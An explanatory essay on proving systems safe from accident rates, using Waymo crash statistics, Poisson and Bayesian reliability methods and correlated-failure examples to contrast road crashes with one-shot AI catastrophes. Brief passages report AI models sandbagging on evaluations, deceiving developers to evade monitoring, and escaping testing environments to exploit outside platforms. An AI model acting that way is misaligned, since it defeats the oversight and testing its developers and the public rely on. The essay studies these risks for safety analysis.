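# Accident Rates and One-Time Catastrophes in Proving AI Systems Safe

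## Two kinds of accident and why the difference matters

Rate-based validation means judging whether a system is safe by counting harmful events per unit of use and comparing the result with a benchmark. Self-driving car companies use it to argue that their cars crash less often than human drivers do. People who build and regulate advanced AI would like equally strong evidence for those systems. But the AI accident they worry about most differs from a car crash in several ways that affect whether counting works.

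Traffic killed 205 people in New York City in 2025, down from 253 the year before, according to NYC DOT's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026). The city's transportation department had counted 47,557 injuries by mid-December, 2,947 of them serious. Many other collisions hurt nobody; in December alone the police logged 7,178 collisions, of which 3,034 injured or killed someone, according to NYPD's *Motor Vehicle Collision Report Statistics*.

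Nobody has figures like these for the other kind of accident, because it has not happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its own models, describes it plainly. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In one scenario, a model enables an expert to develop a new biological weapon, which OpenAI thinks could cause millions of deaths. In another, AI speeds up AI research so much that people can no longer keep control of the system they have built.

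The two cases are closer in total harm than they look. A year of New York traffic causes nearly three thousand serious injuries, which is near the bottom of OpenAI's range. But that harm comes from thousands of separate accidents across the city over the year, while the AI harm would happen all at once or be irreversible.

### What a crash rate measures

An automated vehicle is one that a computer can drive. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a "computer driver" that can do all the driving, whether or not a person sits in the car as a backup.

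To judge such a driver, an analyst needs to know its exposure, which is the amount of use over which events are counted, such as miles driven or, for an AI agent, tasks completed. Dividing the number of events by the exposure gives a rate, such as injury crashes per million miles. Raw counts are misleading because a growing fleet can have more crashes each year even as each mile gets safer. The benchmark is the rate to beat, usually that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and the company reports crash rates well below the benchmark.

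Choosing the benchmark takes some care. Koopman and Widen imagine comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with an average human in a twelve-year-old car whose record includes snow, twilight and some drunk driving. The automated car would look good even if its computer drove rather badly.

Given a fair benchmark, averaging works on the roads because crashes are many, mostly separate, and limited in size.

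San Francisco's traffic data show why the size of a count matters. Traffic deaths there fell from 43 in 2024 to 25 in 2025, according to Axios' *Just 10 SF streets account for a third of car-pedestrian injury crashes* (2026). (Walk SF's *Traffic deaths in San Francisco fell in 2025* (2026) gives 42 for 2024.) Walk SF thought it too soon to tell whether the streets had become that much safer, since the yearly total has risen and fallen since 2014. Pedestrian deaths fell from 24 to 16, while crashes in which a vehicle injured a pedestrian stayed at roughly 400 to 500 a year for five years. A few crashes turning out slightly differently could explain a good part of the change in deaths but would have little effect on a total in the hundreds. In New York, Streetsblog NYC's *Friday’s Headlines* (2025) treats injury crashes as a better yardstick than deaths because there are tens of thousands of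 them a year. The city's record low of 205 deaths was one below the previous record.

Crashes are also mostly independent of one another. The contributing factors that New York police recorded for December's injury crashes include driver inattention (1,916 vehicles), unsafe reversing (214) and alcohol (155), and one driver's inattention in Queens doesn't affect another's drinking in the Bronx. Some crashes do share a cause. An ice storm can cause a whole evening of crashes, and Axios found that ten streets account for about a third of San Francisco's pedestrian injury crashes. But dangerous streets tend to stay dangerous, and the ten streets' share has not changed since before the pandemic, so the average already includes their effect.

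A 2024 crash in San Francisco's West Portal neighborhood killed a family of four, which was terrible but still a modest part of that year's traffic deaths. A crash involving a full coach could kill dozens. It is hard to see how an ordinary collision could kill thousands, so one more crash, however bad, will not greatly change an average taken over a great many crashes.

Two of the assumptions here are independence and stationarity. Independence means that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Stationarity means that the system and its conditions of use stay the same from the period on record through the period the claim covers. Stationarity is already doubtful for automated vehicles, because companies keep changing the software. Koopman and Widen call it problematic to add up miles across several upgrades. Some of those miles were driven by software that has since been replaced.

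### Four features of a feared catastrophe

The AI catastrophe that OpenAI and others describe differs from a car crash in four ways. Each breaks a different assumption, and a remedy for one may not help with the others, so they should not all be grouped together as "catastrophic."

Losses may be correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together, usually because of a common cause, a single fault or outside event that makes many units or safeguards fail at once. When a human driver misjudges a junction, the error is that driver's alone, but a flaw in an AI model is present in every running copy, and whatever triggers it in one place can trigger it elsewhere on the same afternoon. Even a single copy may do damage in many places. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 assessment of a new model, concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and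 work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Correlated failures are not independent, so an analyst learns much less from a thousand failures caused by one flaw than from a thousand with separate causes. A long period without failures may only mean that nothing has yet triggered the flaw.

Losses may have no practical ceiling. They are limited by the number of people alive, but nothing about the event itself keeps the harm to a size that people would expect from a record of ordinary incidents. A crash harms only the people in and around the vehicles. A pathogen that spreads from person to person has no such limit, and OpenAI expects that society would have few safeguards against a new one. The assumption that losses are limited in size therefore fails, because one event could outweigh everything in the record, and nobody could foresee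 it from an average taken beforehand.

A loss is irreversible, in the sense used here, when society cannot repair the damage and carry on with a corrected system. A fatal car crash is irreversible for the person who dies, but afterward investigators can examine the car, engineers can change the software, and the city can redesign the street. The next year's record then reflects what they learned. Accident rates depend on that cycle, because a rate can be measured only if events repeat and people survive to count them. A one-shot catastrophe is a single event so large and irreversible that there is no chance to learn from it and try again. Researchers disagree about whether AI development must at some point pass through a "first critical try," the first occasion on which an AI system's failure would be an irrecoverable catastrophe.

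Finally, the catastrophe may occur under conditions unlike the tests, which is a failure of stationarity. One reason is that AI systems change quickly and gain abilities that earlier models lacked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says the company wants safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It acknowledges that new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. The conditions of use also change. A model that was harmless in a closed test may later have access to money, networks or laboratory equipment. And unlike a car on a test track, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI lists this among the risks it studies under the name "sandbagging," the ability and tendency to respond to an evaluation differently from how the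 model performs under real conditions.

An event can have some of these features and lack others. Koopman and Widen give the example of a defective software update that causes a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company can roll it back. The losses are strongly correlated, and a forecast that assumed what they call "random independent failures" could be badly wrong. But the size of the fleet limits the damage, and the rollback ends it. The company then has a record of what went wrong and can keep operating its cars. The example doesn't depend on AI, since a bad update to the brake controller in ordinary human-driven cars would have the same features.

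The other example is a large power outage that knocks out traffic signals. The crashes would be correlated because they share a cause. The cars would also be driving in conditions that may have been rare or absent in their record, and machine-learning systems tend to be brittle in unfamiliar situations. The outage is still reversible, since the signals come back on.

Failures can also be uncorrelated and still lead to catastrophe. Suppose that the copies of an AI model failed independently of one another, and that just one of them gave a terrorist the missing step in making a contagious weapon. That one failure would be enough. Keeping faults from spreading between copies solves a real problem, but it would not prevent this kind of accident.

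### What counts as a catastrophe in law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

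The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have played one of these parts in it:

- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

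The legislature also excluded risks that come from information anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from harm involving the model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

To meet the definition, the harm must come from a "single incident". Road deaths in New York exceed 50 several times over every year, but they happen in separate crashes. Likewise, an AI product that contributed to 60 deaths one at a time over a year would not meet the definition, however serious those deaths were. But someone could calculate a rate from the record they left.

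The figure of 50 is a policy choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI uses two thresholds. For legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes California's, though its paraphrase mentions 50 fatalities and leaves out the serious injuries. It also notes that the Preparedness Framework, which uses "thousands," may define catastrophic risk differently.

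The legal definition doesn't require all four features either. A cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage would qualify even if its victims had restored everything within a month. California could in principle suffer several such catastrophes, learn from each and estimate a rate, which would be impossible with a one-shot catastrophe. OpenAI comes closer to requiring irreversibility, since the harms it tracks most closely must be "instantaneous or irremediable," but a sudden harm can meet that requirement without being permanent.

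Senate Bill 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth can apply when nobody has been harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless an evaluation was designed to bring out the deception.

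New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California may go further. In November 2026 the California governor's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommended mandatory safety standards, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations followed dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Such an escape may be a precursor, meaning a smaller event or near miss that shares part of its causal path with a catastrophe. Under the 2025 law, a developer whose model escapes without hurting anyone must report the escape only if the model also used deception of the kind the law describes.

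## How a crash record becomes a safety claim

To support a safety claim with a crash rate and a benchmark, an analyst has to work out how much the crash count could have varied by chance. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the judgment goes into deciding which crashes to count and which human drivers to use as the benchmark.

### Counting and dividing

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its most severe category is "serious injury or worse," meaning that police recorded someone in the crash as killed or incapacitated. Crashes count regardless of fault, even when a speeding driver hits a Waymo that is waiting at a red light.

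Waymo includes a crash in its comparison with human drivers only if something touched its car, because police databases of human crashes also leave out untouched vehicles. It excludes freeways too, where it has driven relatively little. Both rules make the comparison fairer, but they also exclude some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an SUV driver who tried to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes this crash both because nothing touched the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway.

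Waymo calculates that through June 2026 its cars had 94.82% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes. Those figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The rates for individual cities are consistent with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles is 0.011 per million miles, which Waymo rounds to 0.01, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21.

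Three is a small number to base a safety claim on. Many more crashes, about 183, involved any reported injury, a rate of 0.67 per million miles compared with a benchmark of 3.77.

### How far chance could have moved the count

Suppose that every mile carries the same tiny probability λ of a crash, and that a crash in one mile has no effect on any other mile. Over N miles the expected number of crashes is λN, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

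P(k) = e^(−λN) × (λN)^k / k!

The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of rare events such as crashes. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, so a count of 100 is uncertain by about 10% and a count of 4 by about 50%. Driving more miles reduces this percentage only because it produces more events.

With three crashes observed, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which three or fewer crashes would have had only a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more would have had a 2.5% chance. These limits correspond to 8.77 and 0.62 expected crashes. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives a range from 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles.

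The top of that range is fourteen times the bottom, so nobody knows Waymo's serious crash rate precisely. But even the top is less than a sixth of the human benchmark. If Waymo's cars were really as dangerous as the benchmark, the chance of three or fewer crashes where 58 were due would be about two in a billion trillion. An error in the benchmark or the counting is far more likely than that, so luck isn't worth worrying about.

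For crashes with any injury, the same method gives 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, which is much tighter because the count is larger.

### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo builds the benchmark from state police records and traffic volumes for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and weights each part of a city by its share of Waymo's own driving. To see why the weighting matters, suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown needs a benchmark of 5.2, the average people would have on the same mix of streets.

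The units have to match as well. An average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed human-driven vehicles per mile. Using human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its any-injury benchmark to account for them. This is probably the easiest adjustment to dispute, because it applies a national estimate to particular cities, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary by location. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

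Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow, so its crash record doesn't support any claim about driving in snow.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. It accounted for unreported crashes by removing the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than by adjusting the human figures.

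Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal records from several companies, which described 977 separate incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these incidents because the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or there had been no real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, but the judgment is still subjective.

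Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which matches the 68% reduction IIHS reports. The Poisson interval around Waymo's rate runs from about 1.0 to 1.6. The researchers would have had to wrongly discard about 140 Waymo crashes to erase the difference.

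The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. IIHS found Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where its cars had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Part of the gap probably also comes from the benchmarks, since IIHS used an average for the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

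IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies. It found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company published how many miles its vehicles had driven.

### When the count is zero

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 through December 2024. A count of zero still puts an upper limit on the rate. With k = 0, the Poisson formula becomes P(0) = e^(−λN). This falls to 5% when λN is 2.996, so at 95% confidence the highest rate compatible with a count of zero is about 3/N. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death can therefore claim only that its rate is below about 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

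*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses this reasoning to calculate how far automated cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

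The 95% here means that cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without killing anyone. It isn't the probability that the cars being tested are safer than human drivers.

A record with no deaths is also the best case. Kalra and Paddock's larger figures allow for some deaths, and they differ because they answer different questions. All the figures below are for 95% confidence.

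| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion comes from the square-root rule. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock give 5 billion miles for a test with a 50% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement, and the 11 billion raises that chance to 80%. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the 100-car fleet.

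*Driving to Safety* concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" on deaths or injuries. Waymo has since roughly done so for injuries. Its 271.3 million miles exceed the 161 million that the table lists for detecting a 20% improvement, and its improvement is much larger than that, which makes it easier to detect.

The software researcher Derek Jones raised a related objection on an engineering mailing list in December 2025, questioning the assumption of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before mass use, not whether a fleet already on the road has been safe. Regulators can see from past statistics that most large airliners had few accidents, but when they certify a new type,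 they need to know whether it will too. I think Strigini is right about the distinction, and it limits what we can conclude from Waymo's success, because the company collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo's record through June 2026 contains at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a speeding SUV hit the cars there from behind, killing one person and injuring five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. That September a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The impact threw him in front of another car, and he died in the hospital, as Understanding AI later reported. (A third death, which CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)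 describes, happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the record's cutoff and outside the areas it covers.)

At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's two fatal crashes give a 95% interval of 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 is well inside that interval, so Waymo's death rate could be several times lower than that of human drivers, or higher. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than fatal crashes.

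Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, the distance needed to support the safety claim at 95% confidence with no deaths. With two deaths, the same claim needs about 578 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a test on deaths alone and does not publish a separate death rate.

Waymo does offer indirect evidence about deaths. When it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The fall in serious injuries is also encouraging, but it implies a similar fall in deaths only if the ratio between the two stays about the same, and it may not. Waymo's definition puts both fatal crashes in the serious category, so deaths probably account for two of its three cases. A driver that rarely makes bad mistakes may be left mainly with crashes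 that other people cause at high speed, but three cases are too few to tell whether this is happening.

### What an analyst believed beforehand

The calculations so far use only a car's miles and crashes. A Bayesian analysis starts from the probabilities that an analyst assigned before the test and updates them with the results, so it might support a stronger safety claim from the same crash-free record.

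Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that it doesn't, unless the analyst already had good reasons for confidence. They considered software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an analyst who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another thousand without one. Applied to cars, 275 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that only the next 14.5 million miles would also be free of deaths.

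This is impractical for the most critical systems. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. An analyst without prior beliefs would need to observe a billion failure-free hours, which is more than 100,000 years, to expect even odds of another billion. Prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on those beliefs. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who needs even odds of a million failure-free hours, but is willing to test for only a thousand, must already believe the system has about those odds before the test begins.

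Such a belief could come from the developer's history. If all n systems built with the developer's methods have been reliable enough, and the analyst began with no opinion about those methods, the probability that the next system will be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system won't be reliable enough.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied Bayesian reasoning to road tests. They were worried that a Bayesian calculation normally needs a curve giving the probability of every possible failure rate, which nobody really has. Analysts tend to pick a convenient curve, and when failures are very rare, its shape can decide the answer.

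Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The analyst states a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no real car's failure rate could go. Many curves fit those two statements, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favorable result. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the death rate is no higher than p is then at least

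θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

In the worst case, the car either just meets its goal or just fails to meet the bound p. Failing by so little makes it as hard as possible to catch in a test. Each mile without a death is slight evidence against the second possibility.

Zhao and colleagues set p to RAND's rate for human drivers and the goal, ε, to a hundredth of that. An analyst who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An analyst who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's 275 million.

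The first analyst has moved only from 90% to 95%, so the apparently large saving depends almost entirely on whether the 90% was justified. Being 90% sure, before a road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is bold. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means even when they can't verify the machine learning.

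After a single death, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, with the same 90% and the same bound. The requirement rises this much because they set the floor at one death in 10^15 miles. In the worst case, a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it. Raising the floor to one in 10^11 miles would cut the requirement to about 710 million. Zhao and colleagues had rare hardware failures in mind, such as a burst tire. Waymo's two known fatal crashes both began with a person running into its car. If crashes like those count, a realistic floor has to include them and would be much higher than one in 10^15 miles.

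### When the software changes

These calculations all assume that the underlying crash rate stays constant, so Koopman and Widen's objection to adding up miles across upgrades applies to Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The strict form of the objection is that each update resets the count to zero.

Most updates are meant as improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. Zhao and colleagues looked at how often human safety drivers took over from automated cars during testing, a rate that tends to fall over the years. A forecast based on that trend would not account for an update that made the car more dangerous until the next failure came surprisingly early. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every version needs some road testing of its own.

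Waymo defends pooling miles from different software releases by noting that road-safety researchers routinely pool data. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for instance, combine data on several manufacturers' systems. Splitting the record by release would leave too few crashes in each part, and most of the miles are recent anyway. Whether a new release is safe is a separate question, which Waymo says it answers before deployment with its own tests and acceptance criteria.

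This seems a fair defense of the crash record as history, since the record shows how Waymo's cars have affected crash rates so far. But the main point still holds under this defense, because the case for the newest release rests on something other than the crash record.

Waymo's total was 170 million miles in December 2025, according to Understanding AI, so the fleet averaged about 3.9 million miles a week over the following half-year. If the whole fleet switched to one new release and had no serious crashes, by the 3/N rule it would need about 14 million miles, or less than four weeks, to show a serious crash rate below the human benchmark. For deaths, at RAND's rate, it would need 275 million miles and about sixteen months, by which time the company would probably have replaced the release. The objection therefore delays a claim about serious injuries by a few weeks per release, during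 which passengers are part of the test, but for deaths it may never be possible to test one release by itself.

Zhao and colleagues propose a method that falls between discarding the old version's record and treating the new version as unchanged. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95% claim above. The analyst states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse. If φ is 100%, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none. If φ is 99%, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

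This happens because testing of the old version began with 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal. That confidence carries over to the new version only through the belief that the new version is no worse, and a 20% doubt about that is larger than the 10% doubt the old version started with. The same mathematics covers a move to a new city, where φ is the confidence that the streets are no more dangerous. In both cases a percentage point or two of doubt can add tens of millions of miles to the driving required, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell 99% confidence from 97%.

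Strigini's reply to Koopman is more modest. He grants that it is normally wrong to assume the car doesn't change, but argues that a claim that fails even when every mile is assumed relevant certainly fails in reality, so the calculation can still expose overconfidence. It can only rule claims out, because a claim that passes still needs an argument that the old miles apply to the new car.

### What the calculation assumes

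The Poisson formula assumes that crashes occur independently from one mile to the next. Real crashes violate this assumption slightly, but analysts can allow for that. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), for example, adds a second unknown to the Bayesian calculation, the probability that one failure will directly follow another. A fault that affects the whole fleet at once, like the one that stopped the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go across Wuhan in April 2026, is harder to allow for.

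A software update can break stationarity, and so can a move to a snowy city.

The assumption that severity is limited is harder to notice because it never appears in the formulas. Waymo counts the San Francisco pileup, which killed one person and injured five, as one event, the same as a crash that seriously injured one person. This simplification is reasonable only if the worst likely crash is no more than perhaps ten times as bad as a typical one.

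Finally, the method needs events that people can survive and count. Waymo put its cars on the road before anyone had established how they affect the rate of deaths, and no one has established it yet. Cities could accept that because, if the cars had been dangerous, a rising number of crashes would have shown it, and someone could have taken the cars off the road.

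## Failures that strike many units at once

A city can use a rising crash count to detect dangerous robotaxis only if the crashes come a few at a time. If one fault can make a whole fleet fail on the same evening, the fleet may have a perfect record until that evening. Statisticians can calculate how much evidence an analyst loses when failures come in groups.

### What a correlated record is worth

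Suppose an analyst has n observations in clusters of m each. They might be car trips, with one cluster for each software release. Results within a cluster tend to match to a degree ρ (rho), the correlation. It is 0 if one result has no bearing on another and 1 if they always come out the same. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that the whole set is worth, is

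n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so the average gets more precise as n grows. Correlated errors tend to have the same sign, so they cancel less. Each observation shares some of its error with the m − 1 others in its cluster, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ, the correlation between outcomes within a cluster, is 0, then 10,000 trips in clusters of 100 provide as much information as 10,000 independent observations. If ρ is 0.1, they provide as much as about 917. If ρ is 1, they provide as much as 100, because every cluster behaves like a single trip.

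Large clusters greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation looks negligible. A million copies of one program, all in one cluster with a ρ of 0.001, provide about as much information as 999 independent observations. Another million copies would add almost nothing, because the effective size of a single cluster cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1,000.

### Two fleets with the same average

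Two hypothetical robotaxi fleets each drive 400 million miles a year and have an expected four deaths a year. That rate, one death per 100 million miles, is close to the human rate that RAND used.

In the ordinary fleet, deaths are independent. In the shared-fault fleet, the cars never kill anyone in normal driving, but the company issues a software release every month, and each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that kills 333 people before anyone can stop it. Over twelve releases, that is 12 × 1/1,000 × 333, or an average of about four deaths a year.

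The ordinary fleet has a 1.8% chance, e^(−4), of going a year without a death. The shared-fault fleet has a 98.8% chance, 0.999^12. The table adds a third fleet, whose releases are ten times as likely to contain the fault.

| Fleet | Expected deaths a year | Chance of a year without deaths | Chance of ten years without deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 1.8% | practically zero |
| Shared fault, 1 in 1,000 per release | 4 | 98.8% | 88.7% |
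| Shared fault, 1 in 100 per release | 40 | 88.6% | 29.9% |

The fleet in the bottom row is about ten times as deadly as human drivers, but most of its years look flawless. An analyst who initially thought the two shared-fault fleets equally likely would assign only a 53% probability to the safer one after a clean year.

The 3/N rule still works, but N must count releases rather than miles. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a fault is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 releases without a fault, which would take 250 years at twelve a year. A company that knew deaths were independent could support the same death rate with 300 million miles without a death, or nine months of driving.

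Miles are the wrong measure of exposure for the shared-fault fleet, because doubling the number of cars would double the miles without adding any releases. It would probably also double the number of people a bad release kills. In the formula for effective sample size, deaths that always come 333 at a time form a cluster with m = 333 and ρ = 1, which reduces 400 million miles to an effective 1.2 million or so.

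The example is deliberately extreme. A real company tests each release before shipping it and would probably notice a problem well before the 333rd death. But in that case, confidence in safety comes from the testing and the emergency stop, and the clean driving record adds very little.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

No robotaxi fleet has had an accident like that. But three times between December 2025 and July 2026, dozens of cars or more got stuck at the same time.

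The clearest case is from Wuhan, where cars in Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service began stopping in the middle of roads on the evening of March 31, 2026. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police told Reuters that nobody was injured.

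The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary explanation. Baidu had not published a detailed cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), though the service had by then quietly restarted in some of Wuhan's outer districts. The fullest public account is a press article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), which attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The lost connection triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped each car where it was. The article reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped and that several drivers behind them could not brake in time and hit them. This is consistent with the police statement only if nobody was hurt in those crashes.

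If the article is right about the cause, every car did what its designers intended. Stopping is reasonable when one car can't determine how to proceed, but it works much less well when a hundred cars stop at once on a city's main ring roads, and testing the response on one car at a time wouldn't reveal this.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

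Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The first few hours went fairly smoothly, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

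A queue can stop many cars at once even if nothing changes in the cars. Suppose the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, most cars hardly wait. If 110 arrive, the line grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are stopped at intersections. Each car's request may be sensible, but all the cars depend on the same staff.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the harm. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks its records miss many more because staff were busy with the emergency, but admits that the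 effects of the cars can be hard to separate from those of the power cut.

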